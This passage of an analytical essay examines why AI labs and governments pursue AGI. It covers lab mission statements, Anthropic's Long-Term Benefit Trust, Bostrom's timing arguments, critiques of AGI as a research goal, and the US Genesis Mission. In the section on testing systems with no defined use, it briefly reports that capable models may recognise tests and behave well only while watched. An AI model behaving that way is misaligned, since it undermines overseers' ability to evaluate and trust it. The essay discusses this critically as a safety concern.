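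The next step in Anthropic's argument was that nobody knew how to make very powerful AI systems behave well, and that researchers could not find out by studying small ones. The company said the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human level. It also said that some safety methods, such as having models debate each other, work only with large models, and that researchers need to see how a method changes as models grow. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, it argued, only experiments on them could prove it to everyone else.

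Anthropic acknowledged that safety research of this kind might speed up the spread of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on outdated systems. It called the choice "a balancing act". It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first kept it for research, then began to release it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This sequence shows that concern about speeding up AI affected at least one decision, but weakened as competitors caught up.

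Anthropic argued that people worried about safety should be among the leaders. It did not claim that a rival had to be kept from winning, which was the race argument Congress heard in 1983. The practical effect is similar, because in both cases the builder has to keep up with whoever is ahead.

Anthropic also described what would prove its approach wrong. In its "pessimistic" scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Anthropic's job would then be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm. It added that developers should assume they may be in this scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they are not. No other founding-era document from these labs contains such a direct statement of when building should stop. But Anthropic didn't specify how much evidence would be sufficient, and it warned that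 a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed.

Anthropic doesn't define AGI in its mission, and prefers the term "transformative AI". According to Willison, its legal purpose in 2021 was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions replaced this improvement with the "long term benefit of humanity". In less formal statements, Anthropic has moved towards the word "safely", which OpenAI dropped from its own mission. It has described its mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI". In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, it wrote of helping to bring humanity "safely" into an era in which such AI has perhaps decisive influence (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Experts told Ortutay that the company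 has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors put the public ahead of profit. Its founders thought this was not enough, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an addition to the usual structure, a trust whose five members have no financial interest in the company.

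Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that have almost no monetary value but let the trustees elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers who helped design the Trust, explains that the trustees would first choose one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. Anthropic promised them this majority within four years. The company picked the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting it.

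The trustees cannot veto a model. They receive advance notice of certain major decisions and can ask for information, though the company may sometimes withhold it, for example to protect customers. If they thought a planned model too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected or replace them with others, who could then vote against it. Anthropic expected the Trust to stay out of everyday business and intervene in extreme events, such as pressure to be first to market with a model without properly checking it for catastrophic risks.

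A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers defend this as a "failsafe" for an experimental arrangement. The required majority rises as the Trust gains power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic had not shown the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. The objection is fair as long as outsiders can't see the exact majorities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the share-sale filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

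### Four later missions

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023 to "understand the true nature of the universe". He said that he had long resisted building AGI but now thought it would happen anyway, and would rather take part than watch. He also argued that a maximally curious AI would protect people because it would find them more interesting than their absence. Curiosity is a poor guarantee of good treatment, since researchers are curious about laboratory animals and still harm some of them.

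Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and called building it the most important technical problem of the time. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to sell nothing until the superintelligence was built, which they thought would protect the work from commercial pressure. They did not say what people would do with it.

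Mark Zuckerberg set out Meta's aim in the letter *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025, a month after the company created its superintelligence lab. He wanted everyone to have a superintelligence that would help them reach their own goals, create things and be better friends. He contrasted this with companies that wanted to automate all valuable work and leave people living on a share of the output. This is an argument about purpose, because it concerns whom superintelligence should serve. Zuckerberg mentioned safety briefly, mainly as a reason to be careful about which models Meta would release openly.

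The Chinese company DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, says it wants to "unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity". In interviews with Chinese media, Liang gave curiosity as his main motive and added that China should contribute original technology instead of always following others. MITI's planners had said the same about Japan's need for original technology. Neither of Liang's reasons concerns the dangers of AGI or any particular use for it.

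| Lab | Goal at founding or launch | Main reason for building | Use named |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Solve intelligence | It would help to solve everything else | None in particular |
| OpenAI | Advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit | A well-meaning lab should be among the leaders | None in 2015, several examples in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Develop advanced AI responsibly | Safety research needs the most capable models | None in its legal purpose |
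| xAI | Understand the universe | AGI is coming anyway | Science, in general terms |
| Safe Superintelligence | Build a safe superintelligence | It is the most important technical problem | None |
| Meta's lab | Personal superintelligence for everyone | Individuals should direct its use | Personal projects and relationships |
| DeepSeek | Unravel the mystery of AGI | Curiosity and original Chinese research | None |

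### Reasons for the builder and reasons for the machine

On the first of the four checks, OpenAI and Anthropic gave fairly specific reasons why a company like theirs should build AGI, but were much vaguer about why the world should have it. OpenAI's 2019 announcement mentions healthcare, education and scientific research, and Anthropic's essay mentions "genuinely beneficial uses". If the charge that nobody asks why means that these two companies never explained themselves, it is wrong, but they mostly answered the narrower question of why they should build AGI.

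The second check also separates the two kinds of reason. Researchers can test Anthropic's claim that safety work needs large models by trying the same work on small ones. Nobody can easily test whether AGI "benefits all of humanity". Read literally, the claim is false if even one person is left worse off, but almost any outcome would satisfy a looser reading. People could see whether OpenAI had missed its newer goals, since they can count how many people have a personal AGI, but the count would not show whether those people were better off.

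OpenAI considered advocacy instead of building AGI, but dismissed it in half a sentence. Anthropic considered research on smaller models and explained at some length why that would not be enough. Neither compared AGI with narrower systems that might bring many of the promised benefits. Anthropic mentions one such system, AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of AI that was already speeding up biology and a sign of how much faster science may go. AlphaFold is also evidence that a useful scientific tool need not be generally intelligent.

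OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trustees had more formal power to refuse than the advisers to the genome project or the Human Brain Project did, but the founders tied that power to the mission. OpenAI's directors must ensure that AGI benefits humanity, so they can delay it or let someone else build it. The Trust shares Anthropic's purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly. A trustee who concluded that nobody should build such systems could still vote for cautious directors, but would have to defend the vote as a responsible way of developing them.

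## The arguments over general intelligence as a goal, 2023–2026

Between 2023 and 2026, philosophers, executives and computer scientists argued openly about why the world should have AGI, a question the labs' mission statements had mostly left vague. Supporters make four main arguments, and each depends heavily on one premise. Critics have disputed those premises, and some also think AGI is a bad research goal, whatever it might achieve.

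### AGI as a means to everything else

In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined AI fitting a century of scientific progress into a decade, as the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom recounts in *Full speed ahead!* DeepMind's founders had a similar hope when they planned to solve intelligence and then everything else. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Disease, poverty and other great problems persist mainly because people lack the knowledge or reasoning to solve them.
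2. AGI would supply far more of both than people can.
3. Therefore building AGI would do more good than working on the problems one at a time.

The argument depends most on the claim that knowledge and reasoning are what people lack. In the example of the rural clinics, patients went undiagnosed partly because blood samples took nine days to reach a laboratory, and a more intelligent machine would not get them there faster. Even Bostrom, who mostly favours building superintelligence, doubts in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that medical breakthroughs from AI just short of AGI would quickly reduce deaths. New treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach enough people to matter.

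A supporter can reply that better reasoning would also help with these obstacles, for instance by picking drugs that are less likely to fail in trials. Bostrom expects a superintelligence that shares human aims to help states coordinate to avoid war. But governments already ignore much sound advice. The premise is true of mathematics, where a correct proof solves the problem without anyone's permission, but much less true of hunger or war. Anyone relying on it would have to say which problems are held back by a lack of reasoning, and would then be close to setting a use goal.

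### The cost of delay

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die fairly soon anyway. His argument has these steps:

1. About 170,000 people die every day.
2. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing.
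3. The years of life gained would outweigh even a large risk that it killed everyone.
4. Therefore people alive today should want it reasonably soon.

Bostrom's simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone's yearly risk of dying would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

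```
(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40
```

This is true for any x below about 97%. That figure is the break-even point for life expectancy, and Bostrom does not recommend accepting such odds. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years, and therefore on superintelligence curing ageing. If it added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would fall to 33%.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. He gives everyone the same constant risk of dying before AGI arrives, about 1 in 40 each year. At that rate, 97.5% of people would survive a one-year delay. If launching today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, waiting a year is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than about 2 percentage points, to below 18%. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is only 0.8% of the world's 8 billion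 people. At this lower death rate, a drop of about 0.6 of a percentage point is enough to justify the wait. Bostrom's simplification makes short delays look roughly three times as harmful as they are.

More elaborate versions of the model give less weight to distant years and allow for safety tests. Under many assumptions, Bostrom finds it best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers would learn most from studying the finished system.

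He also concedes that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years without AGI, it might make sense to wait 50 years. Specialised AI could produce such medicine, so the argument for hurrying towards AGI is also a reason to find out first how much narrower systems could do about ageing.

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work gave great weight to future generations and found that very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake. Haggstrom also thinks most people would refuse to trade a substantial risk of extinction for the chance to live 1,000 years. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes that risk, and notes that Bostrom does not mention consent.

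In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies and would not argue that the view was correct. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the paper's abstract sums up its results in the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which politicians could easily take for advice.

### Why the careful want to lead

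Anthropic is the best-known proponent of the argument that careful developers should be among the leaders, and Haggstrom reports that Amodei still insists on pressing forward. The argument is:

1. Someone will build AGI, whether or not careful developers do.
2. The world will be safer if a careful developer gets there first.
3. Therefore careful developers should compete to build it.

The case for a careful lab building AGI depends on the prediction that someone will build it anyway. People who make this prediction can help it come true, because each new lab gives the others one more rival to worry about. Sam Altman made the prediction, citing Google, when he proposed what became OpenAI, and Elon Musk later used it to justify founding xAI.

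The usual reply is that a lab would change very little by withdrawing alone. This is probably right, but developers could also try to stop together. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI division, calls the competition from less safe models a "collective action problem" that companies and governments must solve together. A developer that accepts this has as much reason to seek an agreement as to build.

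Competition can also increase the risk by making labs hurry. Suppose a reckless lab working alone has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a careful lab would have a 10% chance. If the careful lab joins and is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk falls to 20%. But if competing makes both labs hurry, and their risks rise to 45% and 20%, the overall risk is 32.5%, which is higher than if the careful lab had stayed out. Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to the truth.

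### One general system or many narrow ones

Another argument concerns the value of generality itself:

1. Nobody can list in advance all the problems worth solving.
2. A general system could work on problems that its builders never thought of.
3. It would be worth more than all the narrow systems that people could build for the same money.
4. Therefore AGI is a better goal than any collection of narrow systems.

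Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, writes that a system with an open-ended ability to learn "will be more valuable than anything we've ever known", although he recommends something narrower. In *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, a former engineer imagines an AI that could do what Jeff Bezos does, and asks what it should be doing at any given time. He answers that nobody knows, and that this is "the whole point". People hire an entrepreneur to find opportunities they could not have specified themselves.

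In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that a system that spreads limited computing power over many tasks will do worse at each than one that concentrates on a few. They also doubt that human intelligence is general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a program that easily beats him is not hard to write. On their view, people think their intelligence is general because they cannot see the tasks they are hopeless at.

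Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both replied that a human brain could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time, memory or data.

Their mathematical support is the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. For example, of all possible sequences that begin 0, 1, 0, 1, half continue with 0 and half with 1, so every rule for guessing the next digit is right half the time. In ordinary life, however, patterns usually continue, and a rule based on this will do well on many different problems. The theorem therefore rules out a machine that is best at every conceivable problem, but few people want such a machine. Experiments are needed to find out whether one general model or several narrow ones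 would do better at medicine, law and farming, and the answer may differ from task to task.

### Six traps

Sixteen researchers from universities, companies and non-profit groups argued against AGI as a goal at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

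The word "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus among people who use it for different goals. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by the work it can do, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to define it as AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Goldfeder and colleagues tabulate seven definitions of AGI and find a fault in every one. They list OpenAI's definition twice, once under other authors' names, and find a different fault each time.

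A vague goal makes bad science worse because it is hard to say what would count as failure. For example, some researchers took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", without checking whether this was the same as human imagination.

*Presuming value-neutrality.* Researchers may present a choice about what matters as a purely technical one. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) point out that Google DeepMind's levels of AGI leave out physical tasks. A machine could therefore qualify as AGI without being able to lift a patient out of bed, which matters if its purpose is to care for old people. They conclude that the question of which kinds of machine are worth building is political.

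*Goal lottery.* Luck and money can decide which goals a field adopts. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, took off in the 2010s partly because suitable chips happened to be available. Researchers had neglected it for decades before that, while industry invested in expert systems of the kind DARPA also wanted. This history supports pursuing several goals at once, but it also gives critics reason for caution, because the experts who dismissed deep learning were wrong.

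*Normalized exclusion.* Neither the people AGI would affect nor experts in the fields it is supposed to master have much say in its design. Few university researchers can afford the computing power to compete, so large companies have most of the influence over the goal.

The remaining trap, *generality debt*, is the most relevant to whether a project has a purpose.

### How generality postpones the choice of a use

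Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that will need more work to fix later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues define "generality debt" as relying on a tool's flexibility to postpone important engineering, scientific or social decisions. A developer who says a system will be able to do anything can put off saying what it should do, for whom, and how well.

A medical example makes the cost clearer. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have a certain disease, and a developer can train a model to behave in either of two ways:

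| | Patients flagged | Sick patients found | Healthy patients flagged | Sick patients missed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 100 | 9 | 91 | 1 | 90.8% |
| Sparing model | 20 | 6 | 14 | 4 | 98.2% |

The clinic should prefer the cautious model, which misses only one sick patient, if a cheap blood test can settle doubtful cases, but it may prefer the sparing one if the only way to settle them is risky surgery. A developer working for a particular clinic has to find out which situation the clinic is in before training the model. A developer of a general system can put this off, but training still has to reward something. If it rewards overall accuracy, it will favor the sparing model, and a default measure that nobody chose with patients in mind will determine how many sick people the model misses.

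The clinic must then test the model on its own patients and perhaps adjust it, with less money and less knowledge of the system than the developer had. If it doesn't, patients suffer the consequences. Broad tests of general ability are not much help, because they tend to be collections of unrelated tasks that may not match any user's needs. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do and its performance on data it has never seen. A system can improve on one of these and stay the same on another, so a developer who aims to make a system "more general" still hasn't specified what to improve.

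General-purpose computers were worth building before anyone had decided on all their uses. Their makers did not choose in advance between payrolls and weather forecasts, and customers found uses the makers had not foreseen. This is a good defence of general tools, but general AI models differ from computers in an important way. A computer's owner can choose a program for each use and test it separately. The developer of a general AI model makes many choices during training that affect every later use, such as which answers to reward and which requests to refuse. Collingridge's dilemma also applies, because by the time users discover which choices were wrong, thousands of organisations may depend on the model.

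Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue many of them, and let more people help choose them. They admit that keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better might work. They reject this approach mainly because supporters usually want AGI to unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and because the word attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it.

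Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' case has two weaknesses. First, they don't measure how much worse pursuing AGI makes the traps, most of which existed before AGI became popular. For example, most of the influential earlier papers that Birhane and colleagues read named no social need. Second, if the field must have a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose "the support and benefit of human beings", which is about as vague as OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity. They say researchers can already check whether a technology meets people's needs, but someone must first name the people and the needs.

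### Testing a system that has no defined use

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that AGI's lack of a specific use is a safety problem, because engineers have established methods for testing a system with a specific application, but nobody can properly test an undefined system.

The former engineer who wrote about an AI Jeff Bezos explains how engineers test ordinary products. His firm knew that a sensor had to report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, within a set margin of error, as long as conditions stayed within stated limits. A bridge designer likewise knows how much the bridge may sway under a given load of traffic. Testers can push such a product to its stated limits and see whether it still works. A system meant to act in any environment has no such limits, and most of its actions have no specification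 that defines correct behavior.

Developers can reply that they can specify some things a system must never do without specifying everything it should do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) concentrates on severe harms, because it would be too dangerous to wait for these to happen before deciding how to prevent them. A tester can check whether a model will help someone make a weapon without knowing what else its customers will ask for. Similarly, a hospital can't test every decision a new doctor will make, so it relies on examinations, references and supervision.

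This answers the claim that no useful test is possible, but two difficulties remain. A list of forbidden harms covers only those that someone has thought of. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over, and Haggstrom points to growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic, that models are beginning to understand their situation in this way. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and others argued in *Science* that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can test safely.

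Bostrom's model shows that even an honest test might reveal little about a system's risk. He assumes that a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe also has a 20% chance of failing each test. Such a system would pass three tests in a row about half the time. These tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

Gebru and Torres advise researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety procedures. This would make testing easier, though it would not make every system safe. A program designed to find poisonous chemicals, for example, has a clearly defined use but could still be dangerous.

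### The dispute over the goal's origins

Gebru and Torres also claim that much of the thinking behind AGI has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, whose supporters wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism, which hopes to enhance people with technology, to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. They argue that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, who they say use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

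Other work supports part of Gebru and Torres's argument. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart describe how critics have found racism and bias against disabled people in tests of general intelligence, and some definitions of AGI borrow ideas from research on such tests. But the three, though generally sympathetic to sceptics of AGI, warn that these sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating AGI's supporters as more alike than they are. The labs' own reasons support that warning, since neither Liang Wenfeng's curiosity at DeepSeek nor Altman's rivalry with Google requires belief in any of the seven movements.

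An idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is good. If AGI would cure cancer safely, it would be worth having even if some of its first supporters held ugly views. History is more useful as a guide to where to look for harm. Someone who knows how people misused intelligence tests, for example, has good reason to ask whose abilities a definition of AGI leaves out.

### What the results of 2026 change

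In 2026 AI systems proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics and often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They were also doing a growing share of the leading labs' research. These results weaken the claim that pursuing general ability is empty. A new, computer-checked proof is itself mathematics, so it avoids Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' concern that researchers test proxies, such as benchmark questions, instead of the ability they care about.

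The results also support the argument that AGI would solve other problems, at least where people can check an answer quickly. They are weaker evidence for problems that depend on trials, money or consent. Supporters of general systems can add that models trained for many purposes did much of this work, which counts against the expectation that specialised systems would do better everywhere.

But critics can use the same results. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (March 2026) reports a consensus that nobody has yet achieved AGI, although Goldfeder and colleagues cite others who say it has already arrived. If AI short of AGI can produce these results, people may be able to get many of the promised benefits without AGI. Under Bostrom's own model, progress on ageing by such systems would be a reason to wait longer.

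None of this shows who chose the goal or whether they chose well. AI developers have sensible commercial reasons to start with mathematics and programming, because a computer can check many of the answers and companies will pay for software. Those reasons are not evidence that patients or taxpayers would have put these subjects first.

### Narrower systems

Several researchers propose specialised AI as an ambitious alternative to AGI. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes societies of systems that each specialise in one domain and work together, as a more attainable way to get the practical benefits of AGI. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends models with deep competence in a single area, whose limits people can verify and audit. A clinic, for example, could test such a model under stated conditions. Coordination is the weak point, because if a program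 chooses among enough specialised systems, the combined system may be as general as AGI and will also have to be tested.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any important task they can do, and would also handle tasks they cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns a new task. Learning speed is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but superhuman adaptable intelligence is still a capability goal, and in some ways a more ambitious one than AGI. The definition also depends on which tasks count as "important", and they do not say who would decide.

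### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

In November 2025 Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Suleyman. His announcement is unusual among the labs' statements because he asks what superintelligence is for ("But to what end?") and tries to answer. He proposes a "humanist superintelligence" made of systems that address particular problems, tend to specialise in one domain, and have limited autonomy. He names three uses: medicine, clean energy, and an AI companion for everyone who wants one.

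Medicine fits the description best. Suleyman cites MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that solved 85% of a set of very difficult diagnostic cases, while doctors solved about 20% at most. A hospital could check whether a system like this reduces missed diagnoses. On energy, Suleyman predicts cheap and abundant renewable power and storage before 2040, though he acknowledges that data centres account for a good part of the growth in electricity demand.

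The companion is a poor fit for the domain-specific goal, because a program that helps people learn, get things done and feel supported needs to be competent at almost anything they might bring up. The product menu on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* page also lists a general reasoning model and one for programming. Microsoft may be sincere about specialising and still need general models, but then the domain-specific goal describes only part of what it is building.

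Suleyman writes that he rejects the idea of a race to AGI, but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) saw the launch as a sign that the company meant to catch up in one. Albergotti's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025) reports that Microsoft was prepared to put human control ahead of maximum capability. This would be a sacrifice if less scrupulous rivals moved faster, and Suleyman admits that they might.

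He also writes that people should reject any technology that fails to make their lives better, but he gives nobody outside Microsoft the power to reject one. In September 2026 the company published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its models and asked the public to comment. The code is meant to guide models from 2027 onwards, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Commenters can advise on how the models should behave, but Microsoft will still decide which ones to build.

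### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute went much further on 22 October 2025, when it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would stay in place until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Bloomberg reported the call the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

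The early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Many signatories want AI for medicine and science, and the institute recommends controllable tools for specific problems instead of superintelligence.

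The condition about scientific consensus concerns safety. The condition about public support goes further, because it would let the public refuse even a safe machine that it didn't want. None of the review mechanisms for genome research, brain simulation or AI papers gave anyone that power. The public support condition also comes close to the consent that Haggstrom asks for.

The institute's evidence about public opinion is a poll of Americans, which Hardin (2026) summarises in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. In it, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but a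 person can dislike the lack of regulation and still want their country to win the race. The poll also left out people in other countries, whom superintelligence would affect too.

The statement is short and leaves the hardest details open. It defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, but developers may not know whether a model will do this until they have trained it. It doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or how to measure public support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description covers the safety condition but omits the one about public support.

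Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. A voluntary pause, for example, would give the lead to companies that ignored it. No company can impose a prohibition on its competitors, so this proposal, unlike Microsoft's, depends entirely on governments.

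## Governments take up the goal, 2024–2026

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, proposed making AGI a national goal. The leading recommendation in its annual report was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted multi-year contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the same priority with suppliers that the Pentagon gives its most urgent weapons. They defined AGI as systems that equal or exceed people in every mental domain, then added that it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition conflates AGI with superintelligence, so it was unclear which of them the commissioners wanted Congress to fund.

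The proposal combined a capability goal with a race argument, much like the one Congress heard about Japan in 1983. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI and that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

### Would a crash programme make the country safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to decide wars, and thought the government would have to step in because start-ups could not keep its secrets from foreign spies. He also argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make its systems safe, while a country in a close race could not. This works only if the leader is willing to slow down, and if a large public programme does not make the rival speed up and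 erase the lead.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that nobody knows how to control such a system, so whoever won the race would lose control of what they had built. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that China would rather sabotage an American project, for example by attacking its data centres with malware, than wait for the United States to dominate China. Private laboratories face the same threat, but a declared national race gives a rival more reason to sabotage a project.

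Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions behind the race also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, it is powerful enough to start a war over and to do great damage if its owner loses control. They think the United States and China therefore face a "trust dilemma". The numbers below rank the outcomes for one of the two countries, with 4 the best:

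| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4 | 1 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

A country with these preferences will hold back if it is confident that its rival will too. If the numbers also measure how much better each outcome is, it should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. So inspections that both sides trust could end the race. But if the 4 and the 3 are swapped, the country does better by racing whatever its rival does, and inspections alone won't help. Which table is right, and therefore how strong the case for racing is, depends mainly on whether the winner could control what it had built. The commissioners left that safety question unanswered.

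The original Manhattan Project is also an awkward precedent. Its scientists started work because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The project continued anyway, though one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left.

### What China says it wants

The commission's proposal also relied on a claim about China, for which the journalist Garrison Lovely found very little evidence in the commission's report. China's official plans support part of the claim. The State Council's 2017 plan calls AI a new focus of international competition and sets a goal for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators render as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose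 AI", terms that suggest very different ambitions.

The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 mostly promotes the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Although these are framed as goals for using AI, they measure how widely people adopt it, so a hospital could meet such a target without treating patients any better. The policies support a weaker claim than Helberg's. They show that China's government has publicly committed itself to leading in AI and spreading it through the economy, but they don't rule out a secret AGI programme or one run by a company such as DeepSeek.

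### The Genesis Mission and its missing measure

On 24 November 2025, a year after the commission reported, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), describes a "race for global technology dominance". It compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, as the commission had, but does not adopt the commission's goal. The department was to connect its supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories in a single platform. Researchers would use it to train models on federal data and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments.

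The headline aim is to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". It comes from the department's launch press release, as McKenzie reported for the American Institute of Physics, and does not appear in Trump's order. Doubling productivity in a decade would take growth of about 7.2% a year, but neither the order nor the quoted aim defines productivity or gives a starting level. The energy secretary must report to the president every year on the platform, its users, its partnerships and "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies", but nobody has to combine these into one figure. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes in *The Genesis Mission* that people still have to work out how to define and track research output.

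The choice of measure matters. Suppose an agency spends $10 billion and gets 100 useful discoveries. If Congress halves its budget and discoveries fall to 75, output per dollar rises by 50% even though the country gets fewer discoveries. If AI helps the same scientists write twice as many papers that nobody needs, output per scientist doubles. The word "impact" may be meant to exclude such results, but it also needs a definition.

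Doubling scientific productivity is closer to a use goal than building AGI is, because it is something people want from the machine. But the order of events resembles DARPA's in 1983. Trump ordered the platform first, and gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges it might help with. The department chose 26, ranging from predicting water supplies to producing nuclear weapons. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, published by IFP, a think tank that supports the programme, says that most of them grew out of research already under way at the national laboratories, so the department did not invent problems to suit the machine.

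Some of the challenges are excellent use goals. For nuclear power, the department wants to halve the time projects take and cut operating costs by more than 50%, and anyone with access to the figures could check both. IFP found that other challenges lacked such targets. It pointed out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, and it wanted the department to choose fewer priorities. IFP also wanted the department to ask, for example, whether it meant to reduce electricity costs and by how much.

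### The money, and where it came from

| Source or use of money | Amount | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments by about 15 federal agencies | Over $5 billion | Drawn from the agencies' own funds |
| Commitments by industry | $2.5 billion | Computing, access to models and other help |
| Awards to build the platform | $320 million | Made before July |
| First call for research proposals | $294 million | Selections began in July |
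| White House request for an AI and quantum office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | Both chambers of Congress rejected it |
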